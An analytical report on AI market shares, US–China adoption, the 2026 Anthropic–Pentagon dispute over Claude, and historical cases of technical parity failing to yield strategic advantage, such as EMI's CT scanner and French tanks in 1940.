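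Many companies now have two suppliers. In February 2026, Kharazian (2026) found that 16 percent of Ramp's businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 percent a year earlier. The October figures imply a much larger overlap. In that month 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI, so the share paying both must be at least

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent

At least half of the businesses that pay for AI therefore pay both companies. Kharazian had suggested that either different teams prefer different models or companies were trying a second supplier before choosing one. If most of these companies were about to choose, the overlap should have started to shrink by now.

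### How often the shares have shifted

OpenAI's early lead among companies lasted about two years. In Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI's share had fallen from 50 to 34 percent, while Anthropic's had doubled to 24 percent. The most common reasons companies gave for changing models were security, price and performance. By mid-2025, Anthropic led OpenAI by 32 percent to 25, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). These figures measure use, while Menlo's later ones measure spending, so they can't be combined into one series.

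In Ramp's data, Anthropic passed OpenAI only in April 2026. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was gaining ground again by August. In October, however, OpenAI's share was flat, while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points. SpaceXAI's share rose by twice as much, to 6.3 percent.

Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from such movements that companies change developers easily. The data better fit a weaker claim, that companies added Anthropic mostly without dropping OpenAI. According to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), 14.3 percent of businesses paid Anthropic in October 2025 and 35.8 percent paid OpenAI. A year later Anthropic's share had tripled, and OpenAI's had also risen. The comparison is rough, since both companies' figures jumped by almost seven points between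 April and May 2026, probably because Ramp's sample changed, but OpenAI's customers evidently did not leave in large numbers.

Menlo's figures can be read in a similar way. Total business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in a year. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled even as its share fell from 21 to 9 percent (5.4 × 9 / 21 ≈ 2.3). In a market growing this fast, shares depend mostly on who wins new work. Switching costs protect work that a customer has already built around a model, so they will matter more when growth slows.

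### What happens when a supplier cuts a customer off

A supplier's leverage depends on how much the customer would lose without it:

loss = value of the work per day × days without a replacement + switching costs + any lasting loss of quality

Benchmark parity makes the last term small, because another developer's model can do nearly the same work. The number of days is often the largest factor. If the insurer's agent is worth $20,000 a day and a new supplier needs 60 days of security checks, the delay costs $1.2 million. If the insurer has already approved a second supplier, it might lose one day's work.

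The best-known case is Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. In June 2025, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other providers, restricted access for free users and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. Anthropic restored access in July, after Cognition had bought Windsurf instead.

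Windsurf stayed in business because it could offer other models and get Claude from other providers, but its users clearly wanted Claude, and those providers did not have enough of it at first. The episode is good evidence that a developer can hurt a company that resells its model. An ordinary customer, such as an insurer, faces less danger because Anthropic has no similar reason to cut it off.

Large customers also have leverage. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, so losing a few of these businesses would hurt either developer. The average price of a million tokens also fell 21 percent in a month. This may be partly because customers chose cheaper models, but it still suggests that suppliers can't dictate terms. Companies can also resist developers they don't buy from. Rike and Buchanan list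 United Airlines and eBay among those moving to block AI agents, which would keep even a highly capable agent from booking a flight or making a bid.

### Adoption in the United States and China

Americans are more likely than Chinese people to use AI, but surveys of managers suggest that Chinese companies are more likely than American ones to have adopted it. In the table, the US and Chinese figures for generative AI users come from China Innovation Watch, Microsoft's estimates come from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, and the company figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate*.

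| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI, late 2025 | 42.8% of the population | 54.6% of working-age adults |
| Working-age people who use AI, Microsoft's estimate, November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Companies using generative AI, 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| Companies that have fully implemented it, 2024 | 19% | 24% |

China's official count of 602 million users includes anyone who used a generative AI product in the previous six months. Microsoft's estimate implies only 150 million users of working age, though that is still 2.6 times the American number. Microsoft's estimate may miss many Chinese users because, as The Wire China points out, people who use adapted versions of open models are hard to count.

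Company surveys are even less certain. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three measures of business adoption. Nearly nine in ten managers in a worldwide McKinsey survey said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. In September, 55.9 percent of Ramp's business customers paid for AI. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of American businesses, found that 19.8 percent had used it in the previous two weeks. Since results can range from about 20 to nearly 90 percent depending on the question and sample, an 18-point gap between Chinese and American companies in a single survey is weak evidence of a real difference in adoption.

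Newer surveys report high AI adoption among Chinese companies. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 81 percent of Chinese companies had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69 percent worldwide. In another survey, 13.4 percent of companies had added "digital employees" to their official headcount. Xinhua is a state news agency with reason to present the government's AI policy as a success, and a recruitment platform helped run the second survey. Including software in the headcount also doesn't show how much work it does.

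### Factories and software

RAND's August 2026 study of 1,181 firms helps show what each country uses AI for, though it covers AI developers rather than a sample of the companies that adopt AI. Researchers found 26,629 initial candidates through job records, research papers, patents and model rankings. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reproduces the study's text, which reports that the two countries use similar model designs and that about a fifth of developers in each build general-purpose foundation models.

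Chinese and American developers differ much more in their products. According to Huxiu's *兰德报告揭示中美AI竞争新维度* (2026), 30 percent of Chinese developers work on manufacturing and 26 percent on transport, compared with 15 percent of American developers for each. Larger shares of American developers work on health care (28 percent, versus 17 percent of Chinese developers) and scientific research (10 percent versus 5 percent). The article also reports that 61 percent of the American firms sell only software, compared with 26 percent of the Chinese firms.

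More than half of the Chinese developers belong to a larger company with another main business, such as a carmaker or a power grid operator, and 16 percent develop AI only for internal use. A carmaker that builds its own factory AI doesn't have to negotiate a contract with a supplier. It also doesn't pay an AI company, so market-share data would not include that AI. But a count of firms gives OpenAI and a small robotics workshop equal weight, so it doesn't measure how much either country produces with AI.

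### Whether China bets on diffusion and the United States on the frontier

Many analysts say the United States and China are pursuing different AI strategies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many sectors of the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. He gave the "AI Plus" programme as an example (Chan 2026). In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, set the programme's targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications, which are to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. If the plan works, China could gain more from slightly weaker models than the United States gains from the best ones. Similar arguments have a long history in the study of technology and national power.

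The wording of Chinese policy supports this account. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, contrasts AGI with the Chinese term "general AI", which refers to systems with broad abilities but emphasizes goals such as higher manufacturing productivity.

But China may have had little choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' direction to constraints on the industry as well as Beijing's policy. A company that can't buy enough chips to lead at the frontier has good reason to concentrate on cheap models and practical uses. If the chip shortage ended, some Chinese developers might spend more on the frontier, where dozens of them already compete.

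The American half of the contrast is even weaker, because Americans use AI at a higher rate than Chinese people in both sets of figures above. The United States seems to pursue diffusion through the market, while China pursues it partly through official targets.

Targets can also encourage companies to adopt AI that doesn't help them. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* describes a September 2026 survey of 205 executives in China. Almost half said returns had fallen short of expectations, and many couldn't calculate them. McKinsey's worldwide survey points to a similar problem elsewhere, with only 37 percent of respondents crediting AI with any positive effect on operating earnings.

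### What integration has produced so far

The most cited estimate of AI's effect on the American economy mainly covers the construction of data centers, not their use. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the boom in data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, and GDP was only about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in stock prices, the gain was about 0.6 percent.

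Neither figure includes any benefit from companies working better with AI. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from work done mostly in June. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the increase began before generative AI could have caused it. Carollo and colleagues still expect large effects eventually, because AI is spreading and improving as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

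The small effect so far could mean that AI does little for the companies that use it, or that few companies use it much. Ramp's data fit the second explanation better. The median business in the top 1 percent by AI spending spends $10,200 per employee per month, more than 600 times the $16.32 spent by the median business overall. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Deep integration in a few technology and finance companies would barely affect national productivity, even if it worked very well there.

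Growth in spending had also slowed by autumn. Menlo's 5.4-fold increase covers the year to September 2026, but businesses in Ramp's data spent only 1.65 percent more on AI in October than in September, a pace that would add about 22 percent in a year. Customer service departments are the clearest new source of demand. Their share of spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, though Kharazian thinks they may prefer cheap, fast models to the best ones.

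A large share of the business AI market gives a developer limited power over the economy. Menlo puts total business spending on AI at $177 billion. Even if all of that were American, it would be about half a percent of US GDP, and Anthropic or OpenAI would have only part of it. Spending does understate AI's value when customers get more than they pay for. Software is also an exception. Menlo estimates that sales of the leading developers' coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. A developer that withdrew one of these agents could quickly disrupt the companies that write much of the world's software. Most other businesses would notice little until that software began to fail or fall behind.

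## Military and national-security integration

The best-documented break between an AI developer and a large customer is Anthropic's with the US Department of Defense. In March 2026, the department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. They needed about 210 days, even though other developers had models with similar benchmark scores. Switching an armed force to a new supplier's model can therefore take as long as China's best developers take to match an American model. The dispute also suggests that military integration gives more power to the government than to the developer, at least while several developers can supply suitable models.

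### What lies between a model and a military effect

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a model to compare new satellite images of an airfield with old ones and point out what has changed. Any leading model could attempt this for an ordinary customer, but an analyst on a military network has to wait for many other people to do their work first.

Before a military analyst can use a model on secret images, officials and the developer must agree on what the military may do with it. Engineers then install the model in an approved data center, because secret images can't go to an ordinary commercial service. The Pentagon grades these environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), and secret data needs a higher level. Only chips on the approved network can run copies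 of the model for the analyst, however many chips the developer has elsewhere.

Engineers have to connect the model to the image archive and to the software that shows commanders the results. Testers check whether the model mistakes decoys for aircraft, which public benchmarks don't measure. Analysts have to learn when to distrust the model. Commanders need rules on who may act on its suggestions, and military lawyers have to decide which uses are legal.

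If any of these steps is missing, the model has almost no military effect, however good it is. A model without access to the image archive can't find anything at the airfield, and catching up on benchmarks doesn't give a follower's model that access.

The Pentagon's experience in 2026 gives rough times for some of the steps.

| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ChatGPT and Grok onto an unclassified platform | December 2025 to August 31, 2026 | Almost 9 months |
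| Starting to replace Claude | Official's estimate on March 17 | Over 1 month |
| Testing replacements on classified systems | Still under way on June 8 | 3 months or more |
| Moving about 90 percent of classified work | March 6 to September 10 | 6 months |
| Ending all use of Claude | March 6 to early October | 7 months |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the estimate in the second row, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. The nine months in the first row probably include negotiation as well as technical work, though *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) does mention months of security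 testing.

Training, doctrine and legal review are harder to time because they continue as long as people use the system. In July 2026, more than seven months after the Pentagon announced the unclassified platform, its staff were still teaching sailors to build agents. Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight, can take years to rewrite, though commanders can issue temporary rules much faster.

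Delays of this length matter even to a country with the best models. The highest recent estimates put the American lead over China at about nine months. If the US military had to use the version of a model it first tested, a nine-month approval process could erase that lead.

One official's experience suggests that connecting models to other software and data may save a lot of time. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed US official describes doing in 20 minutes with Claude at home what takes four hours on government systems. The government platform already offered ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so the official had good models at work too. The official blamed the platform's lack of agents, email access and a way for other software to call the models.

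This is one person's guess, and it probably doesn't apply to a whole working day. If a quarter of the official's work could go 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the total gain would be

1 / (0.75 + 0.25 / 12) ≈ 1.3

or about 30 percent more work in a day. That is still a large gain to lose when the models themselves are already available.

### Which developers are inside the American system

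In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included combat, logistics and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. Many pages are heavily redacted, and OpenAI's is the only contract for classified networks among the documents, so the other companies' terms for that work are less clear.

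Most military staff use AI through GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, reports on its expansion beyond Google's Gemini. ChatGPT's military version handles planning documents, logistics and administration, and an OpenAI source gave travel forms as an example. Because much of this work is routine, the number of people with access, three million, is a poor measure of military effect.

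AI developers can also reach the military through contractors. Palantir, an American software company, runs the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence. Palantir gave analysts access to Anthropic's Claude through Maven. Palantir had built the harness that connected Claude to the system and could replace Claude with another model.

| Developer | July 2025 contract | GenAI.mil | Classified systems |
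|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Planned, never added | In use from 2024 to early October 2026, now excluded |
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Since August 2026 | In use, including in Maven |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Since December 2025 | In testing in June 2026 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Up to $200 million | Since August 2026 | Maven users have tried Grok |

The four developers looked equally well placed for military and national-security work in July 2025. Fifteen months later, one of them had no part in that work, for reasons unrelated to its benchmark scores.

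### How Anthropic lost its place

In 2024, Claude became the first frontier model to handle the department's classified work. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its main dates for later events from a court opinion.

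In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. It argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance could violate civil rights, according to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. The Pentagon held that the law and the armed forces, not a private company, should determine how the military uses its tools.

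The government made two threats against Anthropic that don't fit together well, because they imply that Claude is both too important to lose and too dangerous to keep. Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Expands Context on Anthropic-Pentagon Feud*, a log of changes to an NPR story, quotes NPR on both threats. Officials said they might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to allow use of its tools. They also said they might label the company a supply-chain risk.

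On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's order from the same day, barring anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Hegseth's order went much further than banning Claude from military work, since a company that sells trucks to the Pentagon could not have used Claude in its own customer service.

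Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Fortune (2026) called the designation unprecedented, and it affected contractors almost immediately. Capital Brief reports that Reuters expected Lockheed Martin and others to remove Anthropic's technology, and quotes an investor whose defense companies were already replacing Claude.

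Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled for the company. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not punish the supplier elsewhere for refusing.

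On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority also noted that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation abroad. It held that the president and the secretary were the ones to weigh the risks.

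Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said the secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, though the majority had found that Anthropic got both. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned that other firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

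The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the government. A win would help Anthropic with contractors, but it probably wouldn't bring Claude back into Pentagon systems, since the department could buy from someone else.

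### What Claude did in operations

The Pentagon used Claude in its operations against Iran, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it helped. 吳, citing the BBC, reports that Claude organized satellite images and drone video, helped identify possible targets and supported intelligence research. Several of the BBC's sources said this work, including on Iran, continued until early October.

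That is good evidence that a frontier model was part of a real military campaign. It doesn't show how many hours Claude saved, how often it was wrong or whether it changed commanders' decisions. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar teams of analysts doing the same work with and without the model, which isn't possible in a war.

If Claude had been much better for this work than its rivals, the analysts should have noticed a loss when it was replaced. According to Vincent, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, instead told reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. But Michael was defending the decision in a lawsuit at the time, and the users compared newer models with whatever version of Claude they already had. His comment is therefore weak evidence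 about which model was better, though it is better evidence that OpenAI's model was good enough for the work.

Accounts also differ on how smoothly the change went. Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that removal ran past its August target because Claude was in several systems. Both accounts could be true if the delays were outside Maven. That would fit the earlier finding that a customer can change models more easily when its harness accepts more than one. The Pentagon may also have moved Maven first because it mattered most.

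### DeepSeek and the People's Liberation Army

Evidence on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is much thinner. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 essay that the PLA already buys commercial Chinese AI for military use, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for offensive cyber operations. The essay describes these models as "procured" and "deployed" but doesn't give the number of units that have them or any results from exercises. Anthropic was also arguing for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, so its account justifies looking for better evidence but is not enough on its own.

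Procurement records can mislead because they do not show whether soldiers use a system. A call for bids shows only that some unit wants it, and a contract award shows only that a company has promised to supply it. In July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with four frontier developers, but OpenAI's and xAI's models took another 13 months to reach GenAI.mil, and Claude never did.

Procurement records can also miss use of DeepSeek's models. Because the models are open-weight, a PLA laboratory with enough chips can download and run one without signing a contract. It might buy only servers or engineering services, and the record of that purchase need not name DeepSeek.

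PLA engineers still have to connect a downloaded model to sensors and command systems, test it and train people to use it. They also need chips on secure networks, and China has perhaps a sixth to a tenth of American computing capacity. Running a few copies of the model may be enough for planning or finding software flaws. Limited computing capacity is more of a problem for continuously analyzing video from thousands of drones, unless smaller models on the drones do most of the analysis.

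The PLA is probably buying and trying out DeepSeek's models, since they are free, capable and Chinese. It is much less certain that the PLA has fielded them widely.

Open weights also shift power from the developer to the user. DeepSeek can't withdraw a model that the PLA has already downloaded, and it can't enforce limits on use that engineers could remove with further training. If the PLA came to depend on such models, most of the added power would belong to the Chinese state, and DeepSeek might not be paid.

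### Can an armed force field a new capability in weeks?

Anthropic claims that when a new model reaches a capability, the government controlling the model can field that capability "in weeks, not years". Its examples are autonomous targeting, vulnerability discovery and swarm coordination, which need very different amounts of work to field.

Vulnerability discovery fits the claim best. A small team can run the model on ordinary computers to study copies of an opponent's software, with no new weapons and little training for anyone else. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix far more Firefox bugs than usual within weeks. That was defensive work by a willing partner, but an intelligence agency could search for flaws in much the same way. An attack on a real network would still take longer, because the attackers would have to get in and stay hidden.

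Benchmark parity is a poor guide to real-world power in targeting and swarm coordination. A model can't coordinate drones that have no radio link to it, and a commander would be reckless to let it choose targets without having tested it. Even in existing systems, the Pentagon needed seven months to replace one model with others of similar ability. It finished about a month late despite pressure from a presidential order, a fixed deadline and an ongoing conflict.

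The Pentagon's task was harder than the one Anthropic describes in that staff had to keep operations running while they replaced a tool that people relied on. A former defense official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play". The 180-day limit may also have removed any reason to finish in two months. But the task was easier in that Maven, its data connections and its trained users were already in place, and a military with none of these would need longer.

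Anthropic's estimate of "weeks" is most plausible when the supplier already works on the military's classified network. Once OpenAI has approved computers, connections and trained users there, installing its next model might take only weeks of testing. If so, a lead of a few months would be useful to a military that has already done the integration, but of little use to one that hasn't. A PLA unit could be faster than an American one if it needs fewer approvals, but it would still need working connections. "Weeks" is also a reasonable estimate for software used by small expert teams and for updates to systems already in service. Anything else seems more likely to take months, and a new weapon can take years.

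### Whether the state or the developer gains

The simplest reading of the dispute is that the state won. The government removed a leading developer from its systems, and contractors did the same. The government had also threatened to force the developer to supply it. Under the appeals court's ruling, the government can exclude a company for refusing to change contract terms, even if the company has done nothing hostile.

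Yet the department was also more dependent on Anthropic than it wanted to be. Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon kept using Claude in military operations for seven months after calling it a risk. Stanley estimated that if Claude had stopped working on February 27, staff would have needed over a month just to begin replacing it. Claude's built-in restrictions also gave Anthropic some control over individual tasks, since they had already blocked several requests from government users.

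Anthropic's power to cut off the military's access to Claude was real but hard to use. Doing so during a conflict would have made the government much more tempted to invoke the Defense Production Act. If the Pentagon controlled the computers that ran Claude, Anthropic might not have been able to turn it off, though it could have stopped supplying new versions. Depending on Claude also gave the Pentagon a reason to seek alternatives. Officials now want several models at once, and say GenAI.mil was designed partly to prevent dependence on a single vendor.

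Benchmark parity allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic, because the next best models were not much worse than Claude. If Claude could have done something important that no other model could, the Pentagon would have had to give up the capability, accept Anthropic's terms or force the company to comply. Parity therefore weakens each developer's bargaining position with the state. The three remaining suppliers would have more power if they all refused the same term, but each has an incentive to accept it and take the others' work. SpaceX may be harder to exclude than Anthropic was, because it also launches military satellites.

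The military contract contributed little to Anthropic's power. Its maximum value of $200 million would pay for about five days of the computing capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX. In April 2026, a month after the designation, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the share of Ramp's business customers paying for its services. A ban on all commercial dealings with military contractors, the part Judge Lin called illegal, would have been far more damaging.

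Parity among American developers does less to disperse power between countries than it might seem to. Even if four companies have equal models, much of the military power ends up with one government if it can use any of them and exclude any company that refuses. Competition between OpenAI and Google doesn't protect another country if both companies supply the Pentagon.

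## Historical cases of technical parity without strategic parity

Armed forces and companies struggled to turn good technology into power long before AI. Britain had the world's leading carrier force in 1918 but fell behind by 1939, and France lost to Germany in 1940 despite having more tanks. Three theories help explain such results, and each implies that two AI developers with equal benchmark scores could differ greatly in power. Nuclear weapons are the most important exception, since a country with a few dozen warheads may be able to deter one with thousands.

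### Three theories of who gains from a technology

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asks why companies that invent something often earn less from it than others do. He argues that this depends partly on how easy the invention is to copy. Coca-Cola can sell its drink and keep the recipe secret, but a company that sells a machine usually can't stop a rival from buying one and taking it apart.

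An inventor also needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales channels and repair services. Some are generic. Ordinary machinery can make most of a running shoe, so the inventor of a new shoe can easily hire a factory. Others are specialized, like the repair shops Mazda needed for its rotary engine. If an invention is easy to copy and needs specialized assets, the owners of those assets can take most of the profit.

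Complementary assets matter less while companies are still trying out very different designs. Once an industry settles on one design, companies compete on price and scale, and these assets matter more. Near-equal scores among the leading AI models could be a sign that this shift has begun, though the models are still improving much faster than a settled product usually does.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains more, even if others invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have many uses and work well with other inventions. An older theory holds that a country rises by dominating a few new industries. Spreading a technology this widely takes large numbers of ordinary engineers, so Ding gives most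 weight to the schools and training programs that produce them.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz asks why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting and others don't. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarizes his answer. An armed force needs the money to buy or build the technology, and it must be able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. A state that lacks the money may look for an ally instead, but money doesn't help much if the main obstacle is reorganization. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power* gives Horowitz's example of the Soviet navy, which had funds and experts but never built a carrier as capable as the American ones.

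| Theory | What decides who gains | Prediction for AI developers with equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Teece | Ease of copying, and ownership of specialized assets | Owners of scarce chips, sales channels and customer connections earn most of the profit |
| Ding | How widely a country uses the technology | The developer whose country uses AI in more industries sees its country gain more, perhaps over decades |
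| Horowitz | Money and ability to reorganize | The developer whose government can retrain and reorganize its forces adds more to military power |

These predictions concern three different kinds of gain. A cloud company could take most of the profit from a model while the model's home country became more productive and the country's armed forces gained nothing.

### EMI and the CT scanner

EMI, a British company better known for its records, was at first the only company selling CT scanners. A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a picture of a slice through the body. EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield scanned a pig's brain in the late 1960s, and the company began selling scanners in the United States in 1973.

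The scanner was much more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and fast repairs. EMI was poorly prepared to provide either and was slow to realize how much they mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the staff to support it. They copied the scanner's main features and improved on them where they could. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978, EMI had lost its lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979. That year, EMI's losses forced it to accept a takeover by another British company.

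Teece attributes most of EMI's failure to its lack of training and service, but his account includes other causes. In 1977, the American government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which greatly reduced the market. This may explain why EMI had no time to recover, but not why it fell behind two competitors that faced the same rule. The competitors' improvements are a more serious problem for his explanation. If their scanners had become better than EMI's, EMI lost partly because it no longer had the best product.

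Teece thinks EMI could have avoided defeat by partnering with a company like Siemens. He also warns that a partner can learn the technology and become a competitor. Anthropic faces a version of this risk because it rents chips from Google, which sells its own models.

### French and German tanks in 1940

Germany attacked in the west in May 1940 with fewer tanks than France had, and most of the German tanks were light. The figures below are for Germany's ten armored divisions.

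| German tanks | Number | Main weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Panzer I | 554 | Machine guns |
| Panzer II | 920 | 20 mm gun |
| Panzer III | 349 | 37 mm gun |
| Panzer IV | 280 | Short 75 mm gun |
| Czech models | 325 | 37 mm gun |
| Command tanks | 154 | Usually only machine guns |
| Total | 2,582 | |

France had 3,254 tanks on its northeastern front, 26 percent more than Germany. World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch* gives Germany about 2,400, which matches the total above if command tanks are excluded. The Panzer I and II made up 57 percent of the German force, and the best French tanks had thicker armor and more powerful guns than either.

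German tanks had radios, while many French ones did not. A tank commander who finds an unguarded bridge can radio the rest of his unit and cross within minutes. If he has to signal with flags or send a messenger, the enemy may reach the bridge first. Even the French commander in chief, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio in his headquarters, according to HistoryNet.

Radios helped the Germans only because their officers were allowed to act on what they heard. Germany concentrated its tanks in divisions that also had infantry and artillery, and it gave field commanders considerable freedom. France spread many of its tanks among infantry units. Trench Art's *The French S35 Was a Good Tank Wasted by Bad Generals* quotes the German general Heinz Guderian, who thought the French trained for carefully planned movements under conditions arranged in advance. Guderian had championed the German methods,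 so he had reason to credit them with the victory. Still, retraining its officers would have taken France much longer than buying more radios.

Historians disagree about how much these advantages decided the campaign. Karl-Heinz Frieser, who wrote the official German history, argues that the German victory was not inevitable and that both sides had sound military systems, according to the publisher's summary of *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2013). Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* argues against overemphasizing chance, because Guderian had deliberately ordered radios for the tanks. In *Germany's new form of war*, the historian Adam Tooze writes that the campaign largely applied old military principles and that Germany took enormous risks to concentrate its forces.

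The two sides were also unequal in the air. *A Clash of Military Cultures* describes the German air force as superior in both quality and numbers. Tooze calls its advantage slight and attributes it to Germany's decision to commit almost everything to the first attack. On either account, the campaign doesn't show what radio and doctrine would have achieved between otherwise equal armies. The victory was not easy for the German tank crews, as Germany lost 839 tanks in May and June, almost a third of those it started with.

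### Britain's lost lead in aircraft carriers

In 1918, Britain completed HMS Argus, the first carrier with a flat deck along its whole length. By the end of the First World War, its naval air service had 55,000 people and 3,000 aircraft, according to Maritime Foundation's *The role of the aircraft carrier*. Tsukamoto writes in *Naval Air Operation* that Britain was then far ahead of Japan and the United States, but that by 1939 it had only obsolete carriers and aircraft. This slightly overstates the decline, since Britain had commissioned the modern carrier Ark Royal in 1938, but it had clearly lost its lead.

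Britain understood that carrier aircraft could sink battleships, but in 1941 it couldn't mount carrier attacks on Japan's scale. In November 1940, 21 aircraft from one British carrier crippled the Italian battle fleet at Taranto. Thirteen months later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers and about 350 aircraft.

*Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (Van Tol, 1997) gives a mainly organizational explanation. In 1918, Britain moved its naval pilots into the new Royal Air Force, where promotion depended on a belief in long-range bombing. The officers who might have argued for carriers no longer belonged to the navy. The air force also opposed larger carriers because they would have needed aircraft it wanted for other purposes.

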